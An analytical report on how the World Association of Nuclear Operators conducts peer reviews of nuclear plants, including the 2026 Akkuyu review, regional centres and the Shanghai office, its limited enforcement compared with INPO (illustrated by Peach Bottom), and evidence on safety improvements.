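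The simulator stage began in early September. The control room operators worked through three scenarios with simulated equipment failures, according to *Эксперты начали предпусковую проверку первого блока АЭС "Аккую"* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The reviewers watched how the operators controlled the reactor and worked with one another, and assessed the quality of their written procedures. Reviewers and staff were then to discuss reports on the scenarios and look for areas for improvement.

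The team leader was Wang Tingkui. Elmogaz's *روساتوم* identifies him as Chinese and as the head of the crew observation and peer review teams at WANO's Moscow centre. While the stage was still going on, the operator published Wang's praise for the crews. He said they had noticed faults in time and switched confidently to backup controls. But Kovynev had written in 2014 that review teams were not expected to deal with the media during or after a review. The practice may have changed since then, or WANO may treat a quotation in a company statement differently from an interview.

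The main stage lasted two weeks and had ended by 3 November. Seventeen experts from Belarus, Bulgaria, China, Russia, Slovakia and the United States studied documents, watched staff at work and inspected the site. Yeni Akit's *Akkuyu'da devreye alma öncesi kritik inceleme tamamlandı* says that they came from four WANO offices and eight plants: Kursk, Smolensk, Novovoronezh and Leningrad in Russia, the Belarusian plant, Kozloduy in Bulgaria, Bohunice in Slovakia and El Dabaa, which is under construction in Egypt. All eight use, or will use, Russian-designed reactors. Reviewers from these plants could understand Akkuyu quickly, but they were less likely to question habits that their own plants shared. The four Russian plants belong to Rosatom, so some reviewers were assessing a project of their own parent company.

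The director of the Moscow centre and the chief engineer of the Belarusian plant joined in the second week. This resembles the older practice that Wahlström and colleagues describe, in which a senior representative joined for the final week to help the team agree on its conclusions.

Akkuyu Nuclear announced five strengths:

- The simulator closely matched the real unit, because staff quickly copied changes at the plant into the model.
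- Turkish engineers had received thorough training.
- Special software combined design documents with installation data, so staff could check that equipment matched the design.
- The plant had improved its production of purified water.
- It had several layers of protection against wildfires, including early detection and volunteer firefighters.

The company also reported a 95% score for openness during the review, according to ПРАЙМ's *Эксперты определили пять сильных сторон АЭС "Аккую"* (2026). It did not explain the measure, which is different from WANO's confidential overall rating.

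The announcement named no weaknesses, but the team evidently found some things to improve. Yeni Akit says that the team presented its results to the plant's managers and that its proposals would form the basis for corrective actions. The statements do not give the number or subjects of the areas for improvement, or say whether any were safety significant, so readers cannot tell whether the team thought the plant was ready to load fuel.

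Rosatom's head had said in October that the reactor would start in the second half of December, and workers have to load the fuel before that. President Putin had publicly said he was confident that the unit would start in 2026. If the reviewers had found a serious problem in November, the managers would have had to fix it very quickly or miss a date that their government had announced.

### The floating plant

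In 2026, WANO's Moscow centre also reviewed the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant moored at Pevek in the Russian Arctic, whose operator belongs to Rosatom. The review came four years after the previous one, in line with WANO's normal cycle. According to a Rosatom statement carried by Elmogaz, 13 international experts spent two weeks there, observing operating crews and checking documents. A representative from China took part in a related review at the plant's separate unit in St Petersburg.

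Rosatom reported fewer areas for improvement than in 2022 but did not describe any strengths or weaknesses in detail. It published neither count, so outsiders cannot judge even the size of the drop. The plant's director, Viktor Yelagin, said the results put it among the best in Russia, alongside Balakovo and Kalinin. A lower count may well reflect better work at the plant, but it is a poor measure by itself, because a team can combine several related problems into one finding, and one serious weakness can matter more than several minor ones.

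## Who takes part, and how unevenly?

Almost every company that runs a commercial power reactor belongs to WANO, but members differ in how much they do. A fully active member hosts reviews on schedule, reports its own faults so that other plants can learn from them, and corrects the weaknesses that reviewers find. In 2011, when every commercial operator belonged, 21 power stations were overdue for a review and about 30 reactors reported no events.

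These figures come from *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), a lecture that George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, gave to a summer school in Oxford less than five months after the Fukushima accident. They are old, but WANO's later public statements tend to be vaguer.

### Membership

Some WANO members don't run nuclear power plants. By 2003 they included the Murmansk Shipping Company, which ran Russia's nuclear icebreakers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*. WANO's *Tokyo Centre* lists Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which processes nuclear fuel.

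The companies that design and build reactors are the main group missing from WANO. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, said in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that WANO had no vendors or suppliers as members. It could influence them only through the operators that bought from them. Some builders now also own and run the plants they build, as Rosatom does at Akkuyu in Turkey. Prozesky said WANO might have to deal with the supply chain more directly.

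Membership is weak evidence of commitment. A company can join before it has built anything and remain a member for years without reporting a single fault to other members.

### Hosting reviews

WANO needed most of two decades to review every plant. It carried out its first review in 1992 and its 200th in 2003, according to WANO, which averages about 18 a year. Those 200 reviews almost certainly covered fewer than 200 plants, because some plants had hosted more than one. By August 2011 every station in the world had hosted at least one, according to Felgate, who did not say which station came last or when. Its first review may have come as late as 19 years after WANO's first.

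The 21 overdue stations had missed WANO's goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. A plant can replace its managers several times in that period, so its last report would be a poor guide to how it is run now. Most but not all regions carried out follow-up reviews.

WANO adopted the present four-year interval only after Fukushima. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate 2012), an updated version of the lecture, lists it among the planned reforms. Neither Prozesky in 2017 nor WANO today says how many stations are overdue, so it is unclear how many members keep to the shorter schedule.

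### Reporting events

WANO's goal in 2011 was one event report per reactor per year. About 30 reactors, or about 7% of the world total, sent none. WANO calls these "silent" units. Their operators weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a well-run reactor could have an uneventful year. An operator could also meet the goal by reporting one minor fault while withholding a worse one.

Reporting seems to have improved since then. Prozesky said in 2017 that every member had to report events that met defined criteria. He added that WANO still "occasionally" saw silent units, but did not say how many. WANO assessed these units' reporting culture and worked with them to improve it.

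Requiring members to report events cannot help much when a plant manager decides to hide one. In February 2012, workers at Kori 1 in South Korea accidentally cut the reactor off from outside power during a refuelling outage. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service for maintenance. According to Felgate's 2012 lecture, the reactor had no alternating current for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19, and its cooling water warmed from 37°C to 58°C. The station manager concealed all this from the regulator and his own company's headquarters, so WANO could not have passed on any lesson from it.

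Members responded much better to WANO's urgent report on Fukushima the year before, when every plant replied, including the silent ones. The answers were fairly frank. They recorded 218 gaps in which equipment needed after an earthquake did not meet earthquake standards. WANO had asked specific questions and set a deadline, and nuclear plants were under worldwide scrutiny. Routine reporting is harder to sustain because a plant has to volunteer bad news.

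### Acting on what others have learned

Even a good event report is of little use if other plants ignore it. Felgate said 62% of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had. He was also concerned about repeat areas for improvement, a problem Wahlström and colleagues had noticed eight years earlier. By 2017 members had to carry out the recommendations in WANO's Significant Operating Experience Reports. But Prozesky said pressure from electricity markets was weakening some countries' resolve to finish the improvements they had begun after Fukushima.

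Established, successful operators can be as bad as newcomers at learning from other plants. At WANO's general meeting in Berlin in 2003, several described their own failures with unusual honesty. Staff at Philippsburg in Germany had run the plant successfully for 17 years but had lost touch with the rest of the industry. They did not know, for example, that other plants commonly checked that systems were ready before continuing a start-up. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, one of the best-performing American plants, managers overlooked industry information that could have revealed severe corrosion of the reactor vessel much earlier. Other plants had been visiting to copy its methods, and its managers had come to think they had little to learn.

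Hajimu Maeda, WANO's chairman at the time, warned the meeting about operators losing the motivation to learn from others. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, said the organization should be concerned whenever a member was not participating.

Plants that take an active part in WANO still have accidents. *Nuclear Engineering International* described the managers of Paks, the first plant to host a review, as conscientious members. In April 2003 the plant damaged a batch of fuel with badly designed cleaning equipment. It had relied too heavily on a well-known contractor and had not supervised the work independently.

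### How the regional centres differ

Members deal mainly with their regional centre, so the quality of the service they get from WANO depends a lot on which centre they have. Staff numbers are the nearest public guide to the centres' resources. The Paris Centre grew from 40 employees in 2010 to 157 in December 2025, according to WANO's *Paris Centre*, largely because members needed more frequent reviews. The Tokyo Centre has 130, some of them on loan from members. WANO's *Atlanta Centre* lists only 11, but the centre can also draw on INPO's much larger staff. The Atlanta Centre's director, Steve Meng, is also an INPO vice president.

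The centres have also worked differently. INPO's senior leaders meet every quarter to discuss each station in the Atlanta region, and invite the chief nuclear officer of a member company to observe and criticise the meeting, according to WANO's *The value of member engagement in Atlanta Centre*. The difference should narrow as quarterly monitoring spreads to the other regions.

After Fukushima, some in the industry complained that WANO did not deliver its programmes consistently across the regions. Felgate's 2012 list of reforms included an internal assessment of each region and of the London office. The following year WANO strengthened that office and gave its head the title of chief executive. Prozesky, who held that post in 2017, called consistency a primary objective and said work on it was well under way.

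Staff at the plants also noticed the differences. The Paris Centre surveyed the officers who handle WANO business at its members' plants, and they rated the service 4.5 out of 5. But WANO reported that some officers wanted the centres to work more closely together and said few people from other regions came to their meetings. The Paris Centre then invited officers from Tokyo and Moscow.

Differences in frankness are harder to establish because Felgate counted silent reactors and overdue stations without naming them. The concealment at Kori was in South Korea, and a speaker in Berlin also listed falsified data at Sellafield in Britain and at the Japanese utility Tepco. At the same meeting, Aleš John, who chaired the Moscow Centre, told delegates that safety culture had been inadequate throughout the organisation at Paks. Frankness therefore varies between companies within a region, and the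 known cases don't divide simply into open Western operators and secretive ones elsewhere. These cases are a biased sample, because regulators and journalists are more likely to expose a cover-up in Britain or Japan than in Russia or China. The absence of similar cases from Russia and China is therefore weak evidence that operators there report everything.

### Why the choice of centre matters

WANO members can affiliate with a centre for its location or its expertise, so some are outside the region their centre's name suggests. The Atlanta centre serves members in the United States, Canada and Mexico, but also in South Africa, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and China, according to *Message from Steve Meng, Director, WANO Atlanta Centre*.

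Chinese operators are spread across several of WANO's regional centres. The companies that run the Qinshan, Fuqing and Sanmen plants belong to the Tokyo centre. Zhang Yi, the chairman of the company that runs Tianwan, represents the Moscow centre on WANO's governing board. Tianwan has Russian-designed reactors, so its staff can learn a lot from other plants in the Moscow centre.

Members can also change centres. Ukraine's operator agreed in 2019 that Paris would take over its reviews from Moscow, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported. In principle, an operator could choose the centre that would judge it most gently. There is no public evidence that any has done so, but the possibility is a good reason for London to check that all the centres apply the same standard.

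Affiliation also affects who governs WANO. Each centre's three seats on the governing board go to the chair of the centre's own board, the chief executive of its largest member and one other nominee, so an operator that wants influence over the whole association has to gain it through a regional centre.

### Newer nuclear states

People from countries outside the original nuclear powers have chaired the boards of WANO's regional centres. In 2012, S.K. Jain, who had just retired as head of India's state nuclear company, became the first Indian to chair the Tokyo Centre's board. The vote was unanimous, according to World Nuclear News' *Jain to lead WANO Tokyo Centre*. The United Arab Emirates started its first power reactor only in 2020, but Mohamed Al Hammadi, who runs the country's nuclear company according to the World Nuclear Association (2025), already chairs the Atlanta Centre's board.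 The Emirati reactors came from South Korea, which belongs to the Tokyo region, so neither geography nor reactor design explains the affiliation with Atlanta. Access to INPO's methods is a more likely reason.

Many other newcomers are less prepared. Prozesky said in 2017 that about 30 countries had nuclear power, and that the number might grow by as much as half within two decades. Many of the newcomers lacked the necessary infrastructure, and some countries with fast-growing fleets had begun training people too late. The IAEA usually gets involved first and helps the government set up a regulator. WANO typically joins when the future operator is about to sign a construction contract, and offers 17 training modules on subjects such as safety culture and correcting faults. At first, these countries mainly receive help from WANO. They will have few experienced people to lend to other plants'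 reviews until they have run their own reactors for some years.

### Shanghai

China can already supply experienced reviewers, and its operators want their own regional centre. At the end of 2025 the country had 112 reactors in operation, under construction or approved, according to the head of the Chinese Nuclear Society in People's Daily's *China's installed nuclear power capacity exceeds 120 mln kilowatts* (2026). Yet WANO's four centres date from 1989, before China operated a commercial reactor.

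China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), a state company, led the campaign for a fifth centre. CNNC says that it and WANO conceived the idea in 2013 and that WANO's governing board unanimously supported it in Paris in June 2017. CNNC presented the centre as part of President Xi Jinping's policy of participating actively in global governance. China's central ministries and the Shanghai city government also backed the centre.

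CNNC expected the full membership to approve the centre that October. The vote that set up the office came on 21 February 2019, at a general assembly in South Africa, and the members approved a more gradual plan. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* describes three phases:

1. WANO opens a branch office with about 40 staff, under the control of London.
2. The office becomes a support centre, with enough skill and capacity to help the other regions. London still manages it.
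3. The members vote on whether to make it a full regional centre.

WANO's chairman, Jacques Régaldo, said the plan had overwhelming support and called it one of the most significant changes since the association began. Prozesky promised that the office would be international, independent and neutral between reactor technologies. *World Association of Nuclear Operators opens office in Pudong* (2020), an announcement by the Pudong New District government, said the office would also help to promote the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment in infrastructure abroad.

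WANO registered its China branch office in April 2020. According to Dalton (2020), *WANO / Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office*, a foreign director, Joel Bohlmann, led it with three deputies, each from a different Chinese nuclear company. The Chinese industry therefore had a large role but did not lead the office. The pandemic then delayed the transfer and training of staff.

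The Shanghai office has since grown well beyond its planned size. By May 2026 it had 68 staff and a new director, Chen Hua, and had reached the second phase, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. Chen sits on the executive team with the directors of the four regional centres. But Shanghai is still legally a branch of the London office and has no seats of its own on the governing board. If it became a full centre, it would presumably get three seats under the present rules.

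There is a good practical case for promotion, since reviewers and specialists could reach Chinese plants more easily and the other centres would have less work. The main risk is that Chinese plants would leave their present centres and deal mostly with one another. WANO already has a centre with close ties to one national industry, in Atlanta, which INPO runs. But American utilities are mostly private companies, while the Chinese plan had the support of government ministries from the start. WANO could reduce the risk of isolation by continuing to send reviewers from other regions to Chinese plants and Chinese reviewers abroad.

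In 2025 World Nuclear News reported that work on a fifth centre was progressing. More than 400 people from 38 countries attended WANO's general meeting in Tokyo on 28–30 September 2026, but World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) mentions no vote on Shanghai's status. CNNC will host the next general meeting in Shanghai in 2028, seven years later than it originally announced. Members could decide before then, because the 2019 plan provides for an extraordinary meeting to hold the vote.

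## What can WANO do when an operator ignores its findings?

WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. It can take its concerns to the chief executive, send people back to the plant and ask executives from other companies to intervene. As a last resort, it could remove the member, but there is no publicly known case of this. INPO has used similar private pressure in the United States, where the records are much fuller. In its most famous case, that pressure achieved little until the regulator shut the plant.

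### WANO's options, from mildest to most severe

In *Lessons learned WANO action to improve nuclear safety* (2012), Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, described the association as voluntary but listed obligations that every member takes on. Members must host peer reviews and support missions, report complete and accurate performance data, and apply the lessons of events at other plants. Their chief executives must take part in exit meetings. Members must also accept advice from WANO and from other members' chief executives about the need to improve.

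The list followed a vote in October 2011 to strengthen WANO after the Fukushima accident. WANO's governing board and members approved five recommendations from a commission of 14 chief executives and other senior executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), a news summary, says that the changes included "sanctions to apply for non-compliance", but does not say what the sanctions were or who would impose them. WANO's own account of the reforms, published in Nuclear Plant Journal seven years later, says that members must host reviews but mentions no penalty for refusing.

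| Step | Basis in writing | Known use by WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Exit meeting with the chief executive | On Stricker's list | Routine |
| Follow-up visit or support mission | On Stricker's list | Routine |
| Letter to the chief executive or company board | Only the general duty to accept WANO's advice | No public example |
| Approach by other chief executives | On Stricker's list, as a duty to accept their advice | No public example |
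| Referral to a regional or main governing board | WANO's description of the boards mentions no disciplinary role | No public example |
| Suspension or expulsion | Unspecified "sanctions", reportedly approved in 2011 | No public example |

WANO keeps its dealings with members confidential, so it may take the stronger steps even though there are no public examples. A private letter or a phone call between two chief executives would leave no public trace, though an expulsion would be harder to hide.

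The first two steps are a normal part of every review, so they put pressure on an operator only if WANO uses them more insistently than usual, by sending a team back to a plant it is worried about or by repeatedly raising the same weakness with the chief executive. If the managers of a new plant want to load fuel before fixing a "safety significant" problem, WANO can likewise tell the chief executive that this would be a mistake, but the operator and its national regulator make the decision.

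Another chief executive may be more persuasive, because they have had to find the money for similar repairs. But *Nuclear Plant Journal* describes WANO's confidential rating as feedback for the operator's own chief executive, and does not mention showing it to other chief executives.

The regional governing boards are above the regional centres' staff, and the main governing board is above them. According to WANO, the main board's current members include the head of Russia's Rosenergoatom and the executive in charge of EDF's nuclear plants. A small operator would find it hard to ignore such a group. But the board would be in an awkward position if the problem were at one of its own members' plants, especially as their companies run so many of the world's reactors.

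### Why expulsion is a weak threat

If WANO expelled an operator that had refused for years to fix its control room procedures, the plant would keep its licence and continue running, but WANO would lose access to the site and to the plant's event reports and performance data. If the plant later had a serious accident, the remaining members would still suffer the public reaction. Expulsion therefore removes the member that most needs review, and both sides know this, so the threat is not very believable.

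An expelled operator would also lose access to reports from other plants and specialist help from its regional centre, and its regulator or lenders might ask why it was no longer a member. Expulsion would matter most to a company with one or two reactors. A state company with dozens of reactors can learn from its own plants, and its government may not care much about WANO's opinion. The threat of expulsion is probably weakest against the largest members, which are also the hardest for WANO to do without.

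In the chemical industry, informal pressure may do more than the threat of expulsion to make firms follow safety rules. After the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care, and the American Chemistry Council can expel firms that do not comply with it. But research cited by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, gave more credit to executives from leading firms, who pressed their counterparts at industry meetings to follow the rules.

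### What INPO has behind it

American utilities have a stronger reason to stay in INPO than most operators have to stay in WANO. They insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and power interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns. NEIL requires them to be active members of INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. According to the National Commission, no utility had ever left, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from one that did.

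NEIL also charges lower premiums to plants with the best INPO ratings, so a bad evaluation costs a utility money even if the public never hears of it. NEIL staff visit INPO at least once a year to read the ratings, but they cannot take copies.

Other chief executives hear of it too. INPO holds a conference for them each year, usually in November. According to the commission, in about 2010 INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room there and showed them the grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, another 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the sites with a 1. The commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

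Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear matters at the utility NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives were "really challenged by their peers" about what they had done and what results they had seen. Another executive said that when the head of INPO called, "you call him back immediately."

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of how this system developed after Three Mile Island. The utilities are hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin even the best-run company. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation", in which a group of companies polices its own members because they share the damage. In a passage that the National Commission quotes, he says the industry united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

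As with INPO, an accident at one WANO member's plant can hurt all the others, but the chief executives of WANO's members have much weaker ties to one another. INPO could gather everyone responsible for American nuclear power in one room, and they shared a language, a regulator and an insurer. WANO has many more members and holds a general meeting only every two years. An executive from a state-owned company may also worry more about a minister at home than about the opinion of foreign colleagues.

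INPO's other advantage is the NRC, which can order an American plant to shut down. INPO formally meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. WANO lets the operator decide whether to share a report with its national regulator. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, told the National Commission that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they fixed specific safety problems. INPO had no legal power to demand this, but the companies probably found it easier to agree because they knew the NRC could force them to.

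### Peach Bottom, 1984–88

INPO's pressure on a failing operator is best documented at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's head, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board and listed INPO's warnings in order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds the unusually detailed letter, which was marked private and confidential.

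INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984. At the exit meeting, it told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that it was worried about supervision, standards and accountability. It also told them in writing that managers were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. INPO then brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and INPO put the plant in its lowest category, 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent another letter afterwards.

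In April 1986, INPO sent a small team to check progress, and Pate met the two top executives privately about a recent mistake with the reactor's control rods. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them. INPO carried out an early evaluation in October, found some improvement and raised the plant to category 4. The NRC also criticised the management, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

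On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. It had learned that month that control room operators had been seen asleep and had sometimes left the area unattended, according to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. Pate's letter attributes the reports to six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and went to the NRC when nothing changed.

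Documents from the time suggest that the engineers prompted the shutdown, although the National Commission's short history attributes it to INPO's concerns. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision more than two years earlier, and the NRC had reached much the same view. But Pate's chronology does not mention anyone sleeping until the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting review team, so even a good team can miss the worst behaviour. The National Commission says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that rule existed in 1986, INPO did not apply it, because Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after first receiving a 5.

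INPO was more effective once the plant had closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In its plan, the company blamed the operators and the plant, but INPO and the panel thought headquarters was mainly at fault. Pate told the board committee in August 1987 that the company's basic approach had not changed. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and put it back in category 5. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

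In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, but relented when Pate insisted. Staff had described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room. One person recalled a time when everyone in the room was asleep.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He observed that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently no one at headquarters. He sent copies to every director and asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 29 January the company forwarded it to the NRC and accepted full responsibility. Its president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, and several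 other top executives eventually lost their jobs. Later that year, the NRC imposed its largest fine on a utility up to then and, for the first time, fined individual reactor operators.

The case gave INPO a reputation for "clout", but it is also a warning for WANO. Over 27 months, INPO used exit meetings, extra visits, letters and private talks with the chief executive, which are roughly the steps open to WANO, and they did not fix the plant. INPO's criticism forced a change in the company's leadership only after the company had lost the use of both reactors and needed the NRC's permission to restart them. By then, the directors, the co-owners and the insurer all had reasons to listen.

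A regulator also has to be willing to use its power. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a report by an American campaign group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at Davis-Besse prepared an emergency order to close the plant. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. So INPO has strong backing only when the NRC is strong, and in many countries WANO's members answer to weaker regulators.

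### Reviews among governments

The IAEA's reviews carry no penalties either, but they are more public. In June 2025 an OSART team finished a 17-day mission at San'ao, a new plant on China's east coast, at the Chinese government's request. The IAEA published a summary naming three good practices and three areas to improve: training staff to avoid mistakes, completing the plant's arrangements for severe accidents, and making sure people followed the rules when working near energised equipment (IAEA, 2025). By contrast, Akkuyu's operator announced five strengths and no weaknesses after its WANO review.

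The IAEA says that an OSART mission is "not a regulatory inspection". The plant's managers can correct factual errors in the draft report, and the final report goes to the government within three months. A follow-up mission usually comes within two years. Because the government receives the report, its regulator can order the plant to act on it. But the IAEA cannot inspect a plant without an invitation, as Global Nexus Initiative's *Policy Memo 3* points out. A government that expects a bad report can therefore choose not to request a mission.

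The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies peer review to countries instead of plants. Each government presents its report at a review meeting and answers questions from the others (IAEA, 2024). A group of countries then identifies "challenges" for that government to work on. One of Canada's challenges, published by its regulator, the CNSC, was to update a guidance document on emergencies. This pressure is fairly mild, and the convention has no way to enforce the challenges. But a government must answer questions about the same challenge at the next meeting, and anyone can look up whether it has done the work.

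Under a September 2012 agreement, WANO and the IAEA exchange some information that WANO withholds from other outsiders, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This helps them coordinate their reviews but gives neither of them power to act on the findings.

### Does the lack of penalties make operators more candid?

In June 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, called for the association to publish its confidential peer reviews. Jacques Régaldo, who became chairman the next year, said this would not happen soon. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public", he told Nuclear Engineering International. He would not release the results of WANO's review of its own offices either.

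Régaldo was defending secrecy, not the absence of penalties. INPO keeps its reports private but still attaches a penalty to a bad grade. The argument against penalties is that a review team depends on the plant's staff to show it what is wrong. If a bad report could raise the insurance premium or close the plant, managers would have reason to coach their staff and keep quiet about faults that reviewers had not noticed. Reviewers might also soften their findings to avoid harming colleagues whose engineers would one day review them.

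The opposing argument is that an operator can be open about a problem and still not fix it. Repairs cost money now, while the accident they guard against might never happen. Without a penalty, a chief executive can promise a plan and spend the money elsewhere. Philadelphia Electric produced two improvement programmes before the shutdown, but many of the same problems remained in 1987.

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If the lack of penalties makes operators more candid, WANO's reports should contain more serious weaknesses than OSART reports on the same plants, and operators should report fewer minor events after a review body starts to penalise bad results. If the lack of penalties lets operators leave problems unfixed, reviewers should keep finding the same areas for improvement, especially where the national regulator is weak. Plants that are penalised for bad ratings,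 as American ones are, should also fix their problems faster than similar plants elsewhere.

Both arguments could be true, and the public evidence is not enough to settle how much each matters. Bruce B and Pickering in Canada have hosted both WANO reviews and OSART missions, so someone with access to both sets of reports could test the claim about candour directly. The repeated weaknesses that Wahlström and colleagues described fit the second argument, although some of those problems may just have been hard to solve. American plants still report faults to INPO and lend it reviewers even though bad grades cost them money, which is evidence against the strongest form of the first argument. But those plants also know that the NRC may find a problem they hide, and operators in some other countries have less reason to expect that of their regulators.

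Members kept reporting to WANO after it tightened their obligations following Fukushima. Régaldo said in 2013 that there were no longer any "silent" units, though WANO's chief executive was still seeing occasional ones four years later. We can learn little from this about penalties for bad results, because the new pressure was on members to report. An operator that is penalized for hiding an event or refusing a review has a reason to be open, but penalties for poor ratings give it a reason to hide problems.

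WANO could therefore act against members that refuse reviews or withhold reports without punishing those that admit to problems. It would lose less by suspending an operator that keeps reviewers out, since it already learns little from that operator. Penalties for refusing reviews would not have helped at Peach Bottom, where the company hosted INPO's evaluations year after year but did not change enough.

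## Have the reviews made plants safer, and what did Fukushima show?

Nuclear plants shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did in the 1980s, and their workers receive much less radiation. Peer review probably helped, but regulation, better equipment and commercial pressure also pushed plants to improve. There appears to be no public study that isolates the effect of the reviews. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 gives clearer evidence of what the reviews missed. WANO's teams examined how people ran a plant but did not judge whether the sea could flood it.

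### The performance figures

WANO has collected indicators from its members since 1990. The most detailed public figures cover American plants, where INPO's data go back to 1980.

An unplanned automatic shutdown happens when a plant's protection system detects abnormal conditions and stops the reactor. This is the correct response, but a plant with many such shutdowns probably has unreliable equipment or staff who keep making mistakes. The capability factor is the share of a plant's maximum output that it was able to produce. Collective dose is the total radiation that a plant's workers receive.

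The figures in this table come from NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which draws on data from INPO and the NRC.

| Measure, American plants | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor per year (median) | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 |
| Unplanned shutdowns, all reactors together | 285 in 1988 | 44 in 2018 |
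| Capability factor (median) | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000 |
| Collective dose | 1980s level | About one-seventh of that level in 2018 |
| Industrial accident rate | 1980s level | About one-seventh of that level in 2018 |

The regulator's data also show improvement. The number of times plants had to activate their safety systems fell by about nine-tenths over about two decades from the mid-1980s, according to the NRC. PR Newswire's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Operated at High Levels of Safety in 2010* (2011), an industry announcement of WANO's results, reports that in 2010, for the twelfth year running, more than 90% of three important types of backup safety system met the industry's goals for being available when needed.

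Worldwide figures are harder to find. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* (2000) reports that all of WANO's indicators improved consistently for several years, but that shutdowns, radiation dose, waste volumes and capability factor then levelled off. In 2019 INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told a US Senate committee that American plants had improved since 1990 in all 12 areas that make up WANO's combined index. He also said that, by WANO's standards, the US nuclear industry performed better than any other country's.

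Most of these figures are medians or averages, which can hide a bad plant. In 2012 two American plants, San Onofre and Fort Calhoun, were partway through long shutdowns. ANS's *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* points out that these shutdowns barely affected the national results. Weaker American plants have improved as well, since the lower quartile on INPO's index now scores better than the median did in 2006. But a severe accident can happen at a single plant, and a national median cannot show how close the worst plant is to having one.

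### Other explanations for the improvement

The timing makes it hard to give WANO's reviews most of the credit. Unplanned shutdowns at American plants had already fallen from 285 in 1988 to about 200 in 1991, and WANO reviewed its first plant in February 1992. By then INPO had been evaluating American plants for more than a decade. The American figures are therefore better evidence about INPO, which has the backing of insurers and the NRC, than about WANO. Worldwide, the indicators improved during the 1990s, when many plants had not yet hosted a review, and levelled off as the reviews spread. The levelling off doesn't show that the reviews had no effect, because a plant with almost no unplanned shutdowns cannot improve much on that measure.

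Regulation changed over the same period. After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded emergency preparedness, published more information about each plant's performance and paid more attention to human error, according to an NRC fact sheet. In 2000 it introduced a system under which it inspects plants more heavily as their performance declines. About 75% of plants qualified for the lightest level of inspection in the first year, and all of them did by the end of 2019. NEI credits the improvement to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and the use of risk calculations to decide what needs attention, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. INPO's chief executive likewise told the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 that self-regulation had been "one driving factor", according to the World Nuclear Association.

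New technology, changes to plant design and improved water chemistry also explain part of the fall in radiation dose, according to ISOE, an international information system on workers' exposure. ISOE also lists regulation, support from senior managers and the worldwide exchange of experience among the causes. These causes overlap. For example, INPO encouraged utilities to look for single components whose failure could shut down a reactor. When a utility replaces one, the new component prevents the shutdown, but INPO's advice may have led to the replacement.

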